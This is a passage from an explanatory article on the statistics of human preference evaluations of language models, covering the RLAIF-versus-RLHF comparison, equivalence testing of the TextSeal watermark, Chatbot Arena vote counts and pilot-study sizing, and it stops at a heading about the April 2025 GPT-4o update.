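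The overall 51 per cent is uninformative because Choi and colleagues deliberately chose equal numbers of two kinds of pair, using an automatic measure of how faithful a summary is to its source. In 50 pairs, only the model without human feedback passed a threshold on this measure, and it won 70 per cent of them. In the other 50, only the human-feedback model passed, and the model without human feedback won 32 per cent. Chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 1,000 times, so the students did respond to differences between the summaries.

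For the second question, students said which summary was inconsistent with the original post, and for the third they marked the words at fault. They named only the human-feedback model's summary in 36 pairs, only the other model's in 29, both in 25 and neither in 10. Choi and colleagues describe the human-feedback model as significantly worse on consistency, but if the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur almost half the time. Asking about a specific fault was a sensible way to look for a difference that overall preference might miss. But with only 65 pairs in which students faulted just one summary, the comparison could reliably detect a difference only if the same model was at fault in about 70 per cent of them.

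### How later papers describe the result

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* accurately reports that the RLAIF study found no statistically significant preference between RLAIF and RLHF on summaries and helpful dialogue. Others describe the result as a win for RLAIF. According to *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), people preferred the RLAIF models. Srivastava and Aggarwal give RLAIF a 53 per cent win rate over RLHF on summaries, where the study's own figure is 50. They also say AI feedback can "match or exceed" human feedback because AI labellers are more consistent. Consistency may be a real advantage, but RLAIF had no lead over RLHF on summaries.

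Lee, Phatale and colleagues' (2024) conference slides, *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, describe the methods as "on par" for summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness. This understates the difference on harmlessness, where RLAIF had a significant lead of 12 points.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* uses more cautious wording. It presents its human check of 150 pairs as additional evidence on its automatic results and states that the check was not a statistically powered evaluation.

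### Later evidence on AI feedback

In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024), human raters favoured a newer form of AI feedback over RLHF. An AI model compared fresh pairs of answers throughout training, and the model being trained learned directly from those comparisons, without a reward model. The result suggests that people can tell models trained on AI feedback from those trained on human feedback when the training procedures also differ, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the source of the labels.

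*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) questioned the comparison with SFT. Many models had first imitated answers written by GPT-3.5 and then learned from preferences supplied by the stronger GPT-4. This second step often raised their win rates by more than 10 points. But when models imitated GPT-4's answers instead, SFT alone did as well or better. AI feedback may therefore beat SFT partly because it brings in a stronger model. AI judges produced all of these win rates, and the judge was always the model that had supplied the feedback, so the results don't show what people would have noticed.

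The explanation probably accounts for only part of the gain in the RLAIF study. When Lee and colleagues used a labeller of the same size as the model in training, the trained model still beat SFT 68 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent when they used the large labeller.

AI labels are now a routine part of training. For the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), developers generated four answers to each prompt and had the open model gpt-oss-120b score them, with separate instructions for helpfulness and safety. They kept only prompts where the best and worst scores were far enough apart. Discarding close calls should make the labels more reliable, but a smaller check in *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026) offers only thin evidence for this. A counselling expert who couldn't see the AI judge's choices agreed with 62 of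 80, or 77.5 per cent. In one early round of training, the expert agreed with nine of the ten choices where the judge found the largest gap, which was the same rate as for all 20 choices (18 of 20).

AI and human labels often agree, but they aren't interchangeable because their errors can differ. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training* repeats a common description of human feedback as noisy but not very biased, and of AI feedback as biased but not very noisy. Random errors tend to cancel out as a dataset grows, while a consistent preference for one style does not. There is a hint of this in the RLAIF study, where reward models trained on AI labels stopped improving at predicting human choices after a few thousand examples, while those trained on human labels kept improving slightly. The even split between RLAIF and RLHF may therefore depend on the number of labels, and a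 much larger dataset could favour human labels.

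## Watermarked text: showing that a difference is too small to matter

The RLAIF study set no limit on how large a difference could be and still count as negligible, so its 50 per cent result couldn't show that AI and human feedback work equally well. Watermark developers also need to show that a difference is negligible. A watermark is a change to a model that readers aren't supposed to notice, though it isn't an alignment method. A 2026 study tested one against a stated limit.

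### How a watermark changes word choice

Software normally picks each token, a word or part of one, at random according to the model's probabilities. A watermark makes this pick depend on a secret key. In the version developed at Meta and described in *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), the key and the last three tokens determine a number between 0 and 1 for each candidate. The software raises each number to the power of 1/probability and chooses the candidate with the highest result. If two words have probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, and their numbers are 0.5 and 0.7, the results are 0.5^(1/0.6) = 0.31 and 0.7^(1/0.4) = 0.41, so the software chooses the less likely word. The numbers change with the preceding words, and over many contexts the software still chooses the first word 60 per cent of the time. Anyone with the key can recalculate the numbers and see that those of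 the chosen words are unusually high.

On average, this kind of watermark makes no word more or less likely, unlike kinds that favour words from a secret list, which can make the writing worse. But this guarantee covers only one token at a time. When the same three tokens recur, the key produces the same numbers, so the software tends to repeat its earlier choice. With a single key, a repeated prompt would always produce the same answer. TextSeal restores some variety by switching at random to a second key for about a tenth of the tokens. In theory, readers should notice little or no difference, but testing this requires a study with readers.

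### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test can't prove that a difference is exactly zero, only that it is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the most common procedure, which consists of two one-sided tests. For a win rate with a margin of 5 points, the steps are:

1. Assume that the true win rate is 45 per cent or lower, and test whether the data reject this.
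2. Assume that it is 55 per cent or higher, and test whether the data reject that too.
3. Declare the models equivalent only if both tests are significant at the 5 per cent level.

An equivalence test, unlike an ordinary test, starts from the assumption that the difference is at least as large as the margin, so a small study will usually fail to show equivalence.

A confidence interval gives the same answer. Each test allows a 5 per cent risk of error on one side, so the matching interval leaves out 5 per cent at each end and covers 90 per cent. The models count as equivalent if the whole interval lies between 45 and 55 per cent. The overall risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is still 5 per cent, not 10, because the true win rate can't be both below 45 and above 55.

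Combining this test with an ordinary one gives four possible outcomes:

| Votes for the new model | 90% interval | Different from 50%? | Within 5 points of 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 of 100 | 44–60% | Not shown | Not shown |
| 520 of 1,000 | 49.4–54.6% | Not shown | Yes |
| 5,200 of 10,000 | 51.2–52.8% | Yes | Yes |
| 580 of 1,000 | 55.4–60.6% | Yes | No |

With 10,000 votes, the new model is better, but by an amount the researcher had already decided was too small to matter. The study with 100 votes is inconclusive, though researchers often report such results as "no effect". Lakens found that phrase in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them relied on a non-significant test.

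Showing that two equal models differ by less than a chosen margin takes slightly more judgments than detecting a difference as large as that margin. At 80 per cent power, a 5-point margin needs about 860 decisive judgments and a 2-point margin about 5,350, compared with 785 and 4,900 for an ordinary test. If the true win rate is 51 per cent and the margin is 2 points, the study needs about 15,500, because the true rate is only 1 point below the 52 per cent limit.

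### Choosing the margin

Statistics can't determine how large a difference must be to matter. *baymedr*, a guide to software for clinical trials, recommends that experts in the field set the margin or that researchers follow regulators' guidelines. Some medical margins come from patients. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain rated on a 100-millimetre line, where patients begin to say they feel "slightly better" rather than "equal" at a difference of 9 millimetres. For a chatbot, comparable evidence would be the win rate at which users begin to care which version they get.

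When there is no such evidence, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study has the resources to detect. This at least makes researchers commit to a number, but the number depends on their budget. A poorly funded study would get a wide margin and could treat models as equivalent even though users would find them quite different.

Researchers sometimes justify a margin by the spread of the ratings. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because this was about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and partly because raters typically disagreed by more than that. The second reason is weak because disagreement between raters largely averages out over many translations, so a difference smaller than their disagreement could still be real and worth having.

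The margin should be chosen before the study is run, not set afterwards to the narrowest one that the results would pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports margins found afterwards, but calls them exclusion bounds, meaning that the data rule out any larger difference, and doesn't treat them as proof of equivalence. Where a bound was too wide to be useful, the researchers called the result inconclusive.

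### Similarity tests in food science

In a similarity test, a food company that has changed an ingredient sets a limit on the share of people who can tell the old and new products apart. Compusense's *Equivalence Tests and Non inferiority Tests for Sensory Applications* (2018) quotes an ASTM standard that calls this limit the "maximum allowable proportion of distinguishers". Christensen sets out the statistics, which need only one test because the true rate of correct answers can't be below chance. The tester assumes that the share is at or above the limit and rejects that assumption if the score is low enough.

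Some standards have instead recommended running an ordinary difference test with a large enough panel and declaring the products similar if the result isn't significant. Castura (2010), in *Best practices in sensory equivalence testing*, simulated this for triangle tests in which 10 per cent of tasters could truly tell the products apart. The method led to a finding of similarity 60 per cent of the time with 54 tasters, but only 3 per cent of the time with 540. A company could therefore make a finding of similarity more likely by using a smaller panel.

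In a proper similarity test, products that are similar enough are more likely to pass with a larger panel. If the company accepts that up to 20 per cent of people will notice a difference, the same products would pass about a fifth of the time with 54 tasters and about 93 per cent of the time with 540.

Even so, a limit of 20 per cent allows a larger difference than the figure suggests. In a triangle test, it corresponds to a d-prime of about 1.3. If the drinks differed only in sweetness, people asked which was sweeter would be right 82 per cent of the time. Drinks can therefore pass the test even if some people can perceive the difference. ISO (2021) describes the triangle test for similarity as establishing that "a perceptible difference does not result", while the final draft of its standard for a related test, ISO's *Sensory analysis* (2026), more accurately refers to a "meaningful" perceptible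 difference.

### TextSeal's 6,000 pairs

Sander and colleagues had an open OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, answer 6,000 questions in five languages, once with the watermark and once without. The answers were supposed to be 50 to 150 words of plain prose. Three annotators, all native-level speakers with postgraduate education, compared each pair without knowing which answer had the watermark. They could prefer either answer or call the two equally good or equally bad, and the majority decided the verdict.

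The watermarked answer won 643 pairs and the ordinary one 620, with 4,737 ties. Sander and colleagues set a margin of 5 percentage points for the difference between the two shares of wins, counting ties in the total:

difference = (643 − 620) ÷ 6,000 = 0.38 points

standard error = √[(643 + 620) ÷ 6,000²] = 0.59 points

90% interval = 0.38 ± 1.645 × 0.59 = −0.6 to +1.4 points

The interval is well inside the margin, so the watermark passes. Four of the five languages passed separately as well:

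| Language | Watermarked preferred | Ordinary preferred | Ties | 90% interval, points | Decisive split at a 5-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 124 | 146 | 1,730 | −2.5 to +0.3 | 69–31 |
| Arabic | 201 | 181 | 618 | −1.2 to +5.2 | 57–43 |
| Chinese | 84 | 74 | 842 | −1.1 to +3.1 | 66–34 |
| Hindi | 91 | 89 | 820 | −2.0 to +2.4 | 64–36 |
| Japanese | 143 | 130 | 727 | −1.4 to +4.0 | 59–41 |
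| All | 643 | 620 | 4,737 | −0.6 to +1.4 | 62–38 |

Arabic narrowly failed the test because its interval reached 5.2. The result is inconclusive, not evidence that Arabic readers noticed the watermark. The interval extends furthest in the watermark's favour, and it was the widest because Arabic had the fewest ties for its sample size. Even if the watermark made no difference, a sample like this would fail about one time in three.

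### How much a 5-point margin allows

Sander and colleagues give no reason for choosing a margin of 5 points. In their study, 79 per cent of the pairs were ties. If the other 21 per cent had split 13 to 8, a difference of 5 points, one version would have won 62 per cent of the pairs that weren't ties, which many developers would call a clear win.

The watermarked answer won 50.9 per cent of decisive verdicts, with a 90 per cent interval of about 49 to 53. A 62 to 38 preference is therefore very unlikely, and the overall result would have passed even a 2-point margin. The English result is less reassuring because, with only 270 decisive verdicts, it is compatible with a 59 to 41 preference for ordinary text.

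The same margin is also stricter in some languages than in others. In English, where ties were common, a 5-point difference would mean a 69 to 31 split among decisive verdicts, but in Arabic it would mean only 57 to 43. The test Arabic failed was therefore considerably harder in this respect than the one English passed. A developer who cares about people who have a preference could set a second margin for decisive verdicts alone, but this would require a larger sample.

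Sander and colleagues count ties in the total because they regard them as direct evidence that annotators couldn't distinguish the answers. But the annotators were judging quality. The two answers came from separate runs of the model, so an annotator might notice that they gave different explanations and still find them equally good. Ties are therefore good evidence that annotators had no preference, but much weaker evidence that they couldn't tell the answers apart.

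### Noticers lost in a majority vote

Of the 4,737 ties, 706 were pairs on which the three annotators chose three different options. Only two of the four options expressed no preference, so at least one annotator must have preferred one of the answers in each pair. Counting these pairs as ties removed those preferences from the result.

Majority voting can also remove a preference that points consistently in one direction. Suppose that on any pair, each annotator has a 10 per cent chance of noticing the watermark and preferring the ordinary answer, and otherwise calls a tie. Individual votes would run 10 points against the watermark. But at least two annotators out of three would notice on only

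3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 per cent of pairs

so the watermark would comfortably pass with a 5-point margin. In the MaPPO study, a majority vote may have exaggerated a small preference, but when raters can call a tie, it can shrink one instead. Analysing all 18,000 votes, with a correction for votes on the same pair, would avoid this problem.

Careless rating is another concern, because an annotator who always clicked "equally good" would help any watermark pass an equivalence test. Sander and colleagues describe agreement as high because at least two annotators chose the same option on 88 per cent of pairs, but random clicking would produce 62.5 per cent. Agreement was weakest in Japanese, where two annotators chose the same option only 37 per cent of the time. The watermark passed in Japanese, but that is also the language in which it is least clear that the panel could have detected a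 problem.

The data contain a natural positive control that would help settle this. In 91 pairs, exactly one of the two answers was in the wrong script for the language, which any attentive native speaker should have noticed. If annotators overwhelmingly rejected those answers, the ties elsewhere would be more convincing. Sander and colleagues report the number of such pairs but not how annotators voted on them.

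### Thumbs on 20 million Gemini responses

Google DeepMind tested its watermark, SynthID-Text, with users of the Gemini chatbot. The researchers compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on responses with and without the watermark. According to Nature Asia (2024), the experiment covered nearly 20 million responses and suggested that the version of the watermark designed to preserve quality did preserve it.

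Few users click thumbs up or thumbs down. In a chat assistant for software developers, *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found ratings on about 0.6 per cent of turns and in 2 per cent of conversations. If Gemini's users clicked at the same rate, 20 million responses would yield about 120,000 ratings. If these were split equally between the two versions, with about as many thumbs up as down, they would measure the difference in the thumbs-up share to within about 0.6 percentage points. Repeated ratings by the same person would widen that margin somewhat. So even at this low rate, an experiment this large could rule out all but a small effect on approval.

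These users also had an advantage over a hired panel because they were asking their own questions and knew what they needed. But people who click may differ from those who don't, and a slightly duller answer may not annoy anyone enough to make them click.

Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* reports that users "didn't notice a difference" in quality or usefulness. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can't show that, because users rated each response without seeing a second version. Approval could stay the same even if most people would spot the change when reading both versions side by side. Approval may well be the more useful measure for a company deciding whether to add a watermark, since users will normally see only one version, but it is less useful for finding out whether people can perceive the change.

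### Differences that software can find

Software with the secret key flagged 63.3 per cent of TextSeal's watermarked answers, at a threshold that would wrongly flag one ordinary text in 1,000. The answers averaged about 150 tokens, and longer ones would be easier to detect. The watermark therefore changed the text enough for software to identify most answers individually, even though annotators had no overall preference.

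Software can also tell models apart without a key. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected answers to the same prompts from two sources and counted how often two answers had the same token in the same position. They then calculated

distance = average match within source 1 + average match within source 2 − 2 × average match between sources

If both sources use the same model, the averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. To see how large a distance chance could produce, the test can shuffle the answers between the sources many times and recalculate the distance each time. The method resembles a degree-of-difference test with same-model pairs from both models as the baseline, except that software compares the answers.

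With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77 per cent to detect watermarks and quantization, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory. The watermark in this experiment makes some words more likely, so the figure doesn't apply to TextSeal. The test also detected a single pass of further training on 1,000 examples more than half the time. Training on computer code even changed how the model continued passages from Wikipedia. When Gao and colleagues tried the test on commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 of 31 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the models Meta had released.

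Even one-word answers can be enough to tell models apart. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked 94 models to name a smell, a poet, a bird and so on, and recorded how often each model gave each answer. Forty new answers identified the right model 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 1.1 per cent by chance. One model might repeatedly say "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, where most say "lavender". Both are good answers, so a rater would have no reason to prefer either, however often the question came up.

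Almost any alignment intervention changes some of a model's word choices, so a sensitive enough software test will usually find a difference. That alone is no reason to expect users to care. If a panel of raters finds no difference, that shows only that these raters had no detectable preference on these prompts when asked this question, so the models may still differ.

TextSeal's annotators, for example, saw only one watermarked answer to each question. Two watermarked answers to the same question tend to be more alike than two ordinary ones, because most of their tokens depend on the same key. A user who regenerated an answer several times might notice the reduced variety, and so might a rater in a triangle test with two watermarked answers.

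The annotators also read only plain prose. The model that Sander and colleagues used for benchmarks solved 93.3 per cent of a standard set of programming problems with the watermark and 97.0 per cent without it. Every program that failed only with the watermark was missing a line needed to import a standard Python tool. Sander and colleagues then repeated the test with five watermark keys and five ordinary runs. The average was 97.6 per cent with the watermark and 97.1 per cent without it, so the first gap was probably due to chance. Annotators reading short explanations could not have detected such a fault or ruled it out.

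## Chatbot Arena: how many judgments a comparison needs

TextSeal's developers collected verdicts on 6,000 pairs of answers. Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, has collected more than nine million votes on language models, but its leading models are so close that even this many votes often aren't enough to rank two of them.

### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt and receives answers from two models chosen by the site. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the models' names appear only after the visitor votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes a version with four buttons: "A is better", "B is better", "tie" and "both are bad". People may vote as often as they like, but according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the names are hidden affect the ratings.

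The site converts votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a single number. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other:

win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

A gap of 10 points implies a win rate of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−0.025)), or 51.4 per cent. That is 0.0144 above an even split, so the usual sample-size rule gives 2.63 ÷ 0.0144², or about 12,700 decisive judgments.

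| Rating gap | Win rate | Decisive judgments, 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 50.7% | 50,700 |
| 10 points | 51.4% | 12,700 |
| 20 points | 52.9% | 3,200 |
| 50 points | 57.1% | 510 |
| 100 points | 64.0% | 130 |

The table applies directly to a version of the leaderboard that leaves out ties. The main leaderboard counts a tie or "both are bad" as half a vote for each model, and *RSI Arena* (2026) copies this method for its own ratings. About a quarter of the votes on recent models are ties. At that rate, a model with 51.4 per cent of all votes, counting ties this way, has won 51.9 per cent of the decisive votes. Detecting that lead takes about 7,100 decisive votes, or 9,500 votes including ties.

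The ratings also adjust for differences in length and formatting. Developers can run the same kind of analysis on their own data with LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source software behind the leaderboard.

### The top of the leaderboard in November 2026

On 22 November, Arena (2026) listed 427 models, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led by 7 points. Only 34 points separated first place from fifteenth, which means that the leader would win about 55 per cent of votes against the fifteenth model. Slightly earlier figures from Arena include 95 per cent intervals:

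| Model | Rating | Votes | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| Muse Wonder | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3–10 |

If the errors in the two Gemini ratings are independent, the error in the gap between them is √(10² + 5²), or about 11 points. Carbon's 4-point lead could therefore be anything from a 7-point deficit to a 15-point lead, which corresponds to a win rate of 49 to 52 per cent. The votes rule out a strong overall preference for either model, but they don't show which one people prefer.

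Confirming a 4-point lead by comparing the two models directly would take about 79,000 decisive judgments. Arena (2026) rated the top two models 1 point apart in votes on software and IT prompts, and confirming that lead would take about 1.3 million such judgments.

Arena assigns possible ranks cautiously. To find a model's best possible rank, it counts only the models whose whole interval lies above that model's interval, and it treats two models as tied if their ranges of ranks overlap. Muse Wonder and Carbon are tied under this rule, even though the gap between them is 15 points, give or take 12, which would be significant in an ordinary test. This caution is reasonable when a leaderboard compares hundreds of models at once, but a tie doesn't mean that the models are equally good.

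More votes don't correct a bias that affects all of them. In May 2026, the site began counting votes from "direct" chats, in which it sometimes replaces a user's chosen model with two anonymous ones. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. The site now corrects for both biases. A bias that shifted the win rate by only 1.4 percentage points would have as much effect as a 10-point rating gap.

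Companies can also test several unreleased models under code names before choosing one to release. If five versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 5 points, the best-scoring version will look about 6 points better than it is. The site marks the rating of a model tested this way as "preliminary" until the model has received enough votes after its release.

### Comparing two versions directly

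Arena's ratings mostly compare two models through their results against other models. This is efficient for ranking hundreds of models, but wasteful for a developer who only wants to compare two versions of one model. If the developer collects 10,000 votes that compare the two versions directly, the estimated rating gap has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If each version instead gets 5,000 votes against models with known ratings, the standard error is about 6.9 points. Matching the precision of the direct comparison would then take four times as many votes.

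A direct comparison may have the further advantage of needing fewer judgments when the models are closely related. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Arena votes. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7 per cent of the decisive votes between them, although their results against other models predicted only 60.3 per cent. Across pairs of versions of the same model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times as large as the ratings implied. At that ratio, a 10-point rating gap would mean a win rate of 52.0 per cent instead of 51.4, and detecting it would take about 6,800 decisive judgments instead of 12,700.

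Thurstone's model offers an explanation. If two answers share most of their strengths and weaknesses, many of the random influences on a rater's impressions affect both answers equally and cancel out. The remaining differences are easier to see:

multiplier = 1 ÷ √(1 − correlation between the impressions)

A multiplier of 1.37 implies a correlation of 0.47 if impressions of unrelated models are uncorrelated. Versions of the same starting model trained with different alignment methods may be even more alike, though Bakshi and colleagues didn't study such pairs.

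The size of the advantage is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval for the multiplier of 1.20 to 1.76. The multiplier falls to 1.19 if ties count as half a vote. Voters called a tie in 44 per cent of votes between versions of one model, compared with 35 per cent between unrelated models. At the 44 per cent rate, 6,800 decisive judgments would require about 12,000 votes.

### Lee's analysis of Arena and MT-Bench

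Lee's analysis of January 2026 asked how often human comparisons are large enough to detect the differences they measure. It covered 34 pairs of Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes each, and 15 pairs from MT-Bench, a fixed set of prompts on which people also compared models. The number of judgments needed for 90 per cent power is in brackets:

| | Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Median margin | 0.32 (26) | 0.29 (32) |
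| Margin that a quarter of pairs fall below | 0.19 (73) | 0.19 (75) |
| Margin that a tenth of pairs fall below | 0.08 (395) | 0.05 (1,175) |
| Pairs with a margin of 0.10 or less | 6 of 34 | 3 of 15 |
| Median margin among those close pairs | 0.07 (506) | 0.04 (1,878) |

Most of these comparisons were easy because the models were far apart. A margin of 0.32 is a win rate of 82 per cent, or a gap of about 265 rating points. A model that far behind the leader ranks around 250th on the November leaderboard without ties. A developer choosing between two alignment methods is much more likely to face a gap like those between the close pairs.

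With so few pairs, the table gives only a rough idea of how common close comparisons are. Six of the 34 Chatbot Arena pairs are close, which is 18 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 7 to 35 per cent. The interval for MT-Bench is 4 to 48 per cent, so the data don't show that close pairs are more common on one than the other.

Lee also examined votes on AI-written code, which people could run before choosing. Of the 66 pairs of models, 27 had a margin of 0.10 or less. Being able to run the code evidently didn't make every choice obvious, but the analysis included pairs with as few as ten decisive votes. A margin measured with ten votes has a standard error of 0.16, so many of the 27 could have true margins above 0.10.

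In the table, MT-Bench's margins are smaller than Arena's at the median and among the closest pairs. This doesn't support Lee's conclusion that curated prompts such as MT-Bench's produce larger margins. Another comparison in the paper, with equal numbers of votes, does favour MT-Bench, but it seems to include many more Arena pairs.

The proposed reason for the advantage is that preferences vary less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench. For pairs of models that appeared in both datasets, the variance between prompts was about 1.5 times as high in the Arena. But nearly every Arena prompt had only one vote for a given pair, so the "win rate" on each was either 0 or 100 per cent, and the variance includes the randomness of individual votes. The Arena variance was 0.102, which is about what a model would produce if it had the same 88 per cent chance of winning on every prompt, with no variation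 between prompts.

Using a new prompt for each vote is an advantage. Each vote is then an independent draw with the same average chance of a win, no matter how much the models' relative quality varies between prompts, so there is no design effect from repeated prompts.

### Choosing which prompts to judge

A developer may be able to save judgments by concentrating on prompts that better reveal the difference between models. Lee's theory describes when this works. It measures the information in a vote by how strongly the vote distinguishes the true win rate from a coin toss. This is about 2 × margin², so a vote on a prompt with a margin of 0.20 carries as much information as four votes on a prompt with a margin of 0.10. The total information grows with the number of votes and the average squared margin.

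If a new model wins 54 per cent of the time on each of ten kinds of prompt, a study needs about 1,640 decisive judgments. Choosing different kinds of prompt can't reduce this number, because every vote is equally informative. Lee proves more generally that when nobody knows which prompts matter, dividing votes in proportion to how common each kind of prompt is gives the best guaranteed performance, up to a constant factor.

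If instead the model wins 70 per cent of the time on two kinds of prompt and 50 per cent on the other eight, its overall win rate is still 54 per cent, so a study using all ten kinds would still need 1,640 judgments. A study using only the two kinds where it wins more often would need 66. The developer could first collect about 25 judgments on each kind, then test the two with the largest margins using new judgments. The new judgments are essential because the largest margins in a small sample are partly luck. The result would apply only to the two kinds tested.

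This two-stage method helped little when Lee tried it on existing votes. On MT-Bench, average power rose from 6.7 to 8.1 per cent. In the Arena, it did not improve power on average and sometimes lowered it, because the first stage used up votes without finding more informative prompts.

Arena's "Expert" category is a practical attempt to select informative prompts. It contains the hardest 5.5 per cent of prompts, and Arena reports that they separate models more sharply. If a developer has to wait for these prompts to arrive among all the others, the margin on them must be more than four times the overall margin to make up for the smaller sample. If the developer can choose the prompts, any increase in the margin helps, provided the goal is to compare performance on difficult prompts.

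An ordinary win-rate test can miss differences that are detectable in theory. Suppose the new model wins 60 per cent of the time on half the prompts and 40 per cent on the other half. Its average squared margin is the same as that of a model that wins 60 per cent of the time on every prompt, an advantage that takes 263 judgments to detect. But the opposite effects cancel, as opposite tastes do among people, so the overall win rate is 50 per cent and the test can't detect the difference however many votes are collected.

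The test in Lee's proof avoids this problem by using the true margin on each prompt, which a real study doesn't know. If the two kinds of prompt are mixed, with one vote per prompt and nothing to indicate which kind it is, the votes look like coin tosses. A developer who suspects opposite effects has to name the groups in advance and test them separately. With two groups, this would take about 310 judgments per group, allowing for the extra chance of a false positive. Benchmark results from Ivison and colleagues suggest one such division, between coding, where PPO did better than DPO, and truthfulness, where it did worse.

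### What a pilot of 50 judgments can show

Lee advises developers to run a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgments and use the observed margin to plan the main study. In one example, a pilot of 50 judgments gives a win rate of 56 per cent. The margin over an even split is 0.06, so the main study needs 2.63 ÷ 0.06², or about 731 judgments.

A pilot of 50 judgments can't establish a 6-point margin. Its standard error is 0.5 ÷ √50, or 7 points, so the 95 per cent interval around the observed 56 per cent runs from 42 to 70 per cent. The main study would need only 66 judgments if the true win rate were 70 per cent, but there would be no difference to detect if it were 50 per cent. Two equally good models would produce a margin of 6 points or more in 48 per cent of such pilots.

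If a pilot overestimates the margin, the main study will be too small. If the true win rate in Lee's example were 53 per cent, 731 judgments would detect the difference only about 37 per cent of the time. If the pilot instead underestimates the margin, a developer might abandon a real improvement.

Lee offers some evidence that early votes are informative. When Arena pairs were ranked by their margins after 50 votes, the order closely matched the final one, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But those pairs ranged from nearly even to very one-sided. Fifty votes are easily enough to tell an 80 per cent win rate from a 55 per cent one, but not enough to tell 56 per cent from 53 per cent.

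It is safer to base the sample size on the smallest margin that would affect the developer's decision. A pilot is still useful for finding unclear instructions, estimating how many votes will be ties and detecting very large differences. With 50 decisive judgments, it can reliably detect a win rate of 73 per cent.

### Repeat voters and rising standards

Lee's sample sizes assume that votes are independent. The paper checks this for votes on the same prompt and finds almost no effect, but nearly every prompt had only one vote per pair, so the check had very little data. It doesn't check whether votes by the same person resemble each other.

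Repeat voters may matter little for any one pair of models in the Arena, because the site draws models from a large pool and a frequent voter's choices are spread over many pairs. Bakshi and colleagues found that the 2024 votes varied 1.71 times as much as independent votes should under their model. Repeat voters may be partly responsible, but ratings that fitted some pairs badly would have the same effect.

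The assumption is riskier for a developer's own panel, where each person may judge many pairs from the same two models. Even a slight correlation among one person's votes can double the number of votes needed. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found a similar effect in repeated ratings. By one measure, accounting for each rater's behaviour across items raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in another.

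People can also become harder to satisfy while a study is running. Chen and colleagues examined about 1.26 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024 on models that had not changed. In 14 pairs of models with many votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent. The share also rose among votes from the same network address, so new visitors can't fully explain the increase. Yet the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat in 2024, so people's preferences between the models were not changing.

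When undecided votes count as half a win for each model, a rise in their share can shrink the rating gap even if preferences stay the same. Suppose 35 per cent of votes on a pair are ties or "both are bad", and the rest split 60 to 40. The better model then scores 56.5 per cent, equivalent to a gap of 45 points. If the undecided share rises to 43 per cent, the gap falls to 40 points, although the decisive votes still split 60 to 40. Developers should therefore collect votes on both methods over the same period and report the undecided votes separately.

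### Stable rankings and precise differences

A ranking can become stable long before the differences between the ranked systems are known precisely. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) collected more than 120,000 comparisons of seven systems that read text aloud in Indian languages, made by more than 1,900 native speakers. To find out how many raters were needed, the researchers repeated the ranking with fewer raters and called the result stable when its rank correlation with the full ranking reached 0.95.

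Stable results required about 200 raters for five systems and about 100 for seven. With 200 raters, they also required about 1,000 different sentences for five or seven systems and 500 for three. These numbers are modest because some of the systems had very different ratings. The best was rated 1,129 and the worst 806, so the best should beat the worst about 86 per cent of the time.

The definition of stability may explain why seven systems needed fewer raters than five. If two neighbouring systems swap places in a ranking of five, the rank correlation falls to 0.90, which misses the target. In a ranking of seven, the same swap only lowers it to 0.96, which meets the target. A ranking of seven can therefore count as stable with two neighbours in the wrong order, even though a developer comparing similar alignment methods usually wants to know which of two such neighbours is better.

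The ratings themselves were still imprecise. The 95 per cent intervals averaged about 17 points wide with five systems and 200 raters, and about 21 with seven systems and 100 raters. If two systems each have a 17-point interval, the gap between them is uncertain by about 12 points either way. The study could then reliably detect only gaps of about 20 points or more, equivalent to a win rate of at least 53 per cent. Even with all the raters, Anand and colleagues could not separate second place from third, which were 5 points apart, although each system had taken part in more than 33,000 comparisons.

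## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: users approved, expert testers had doubts

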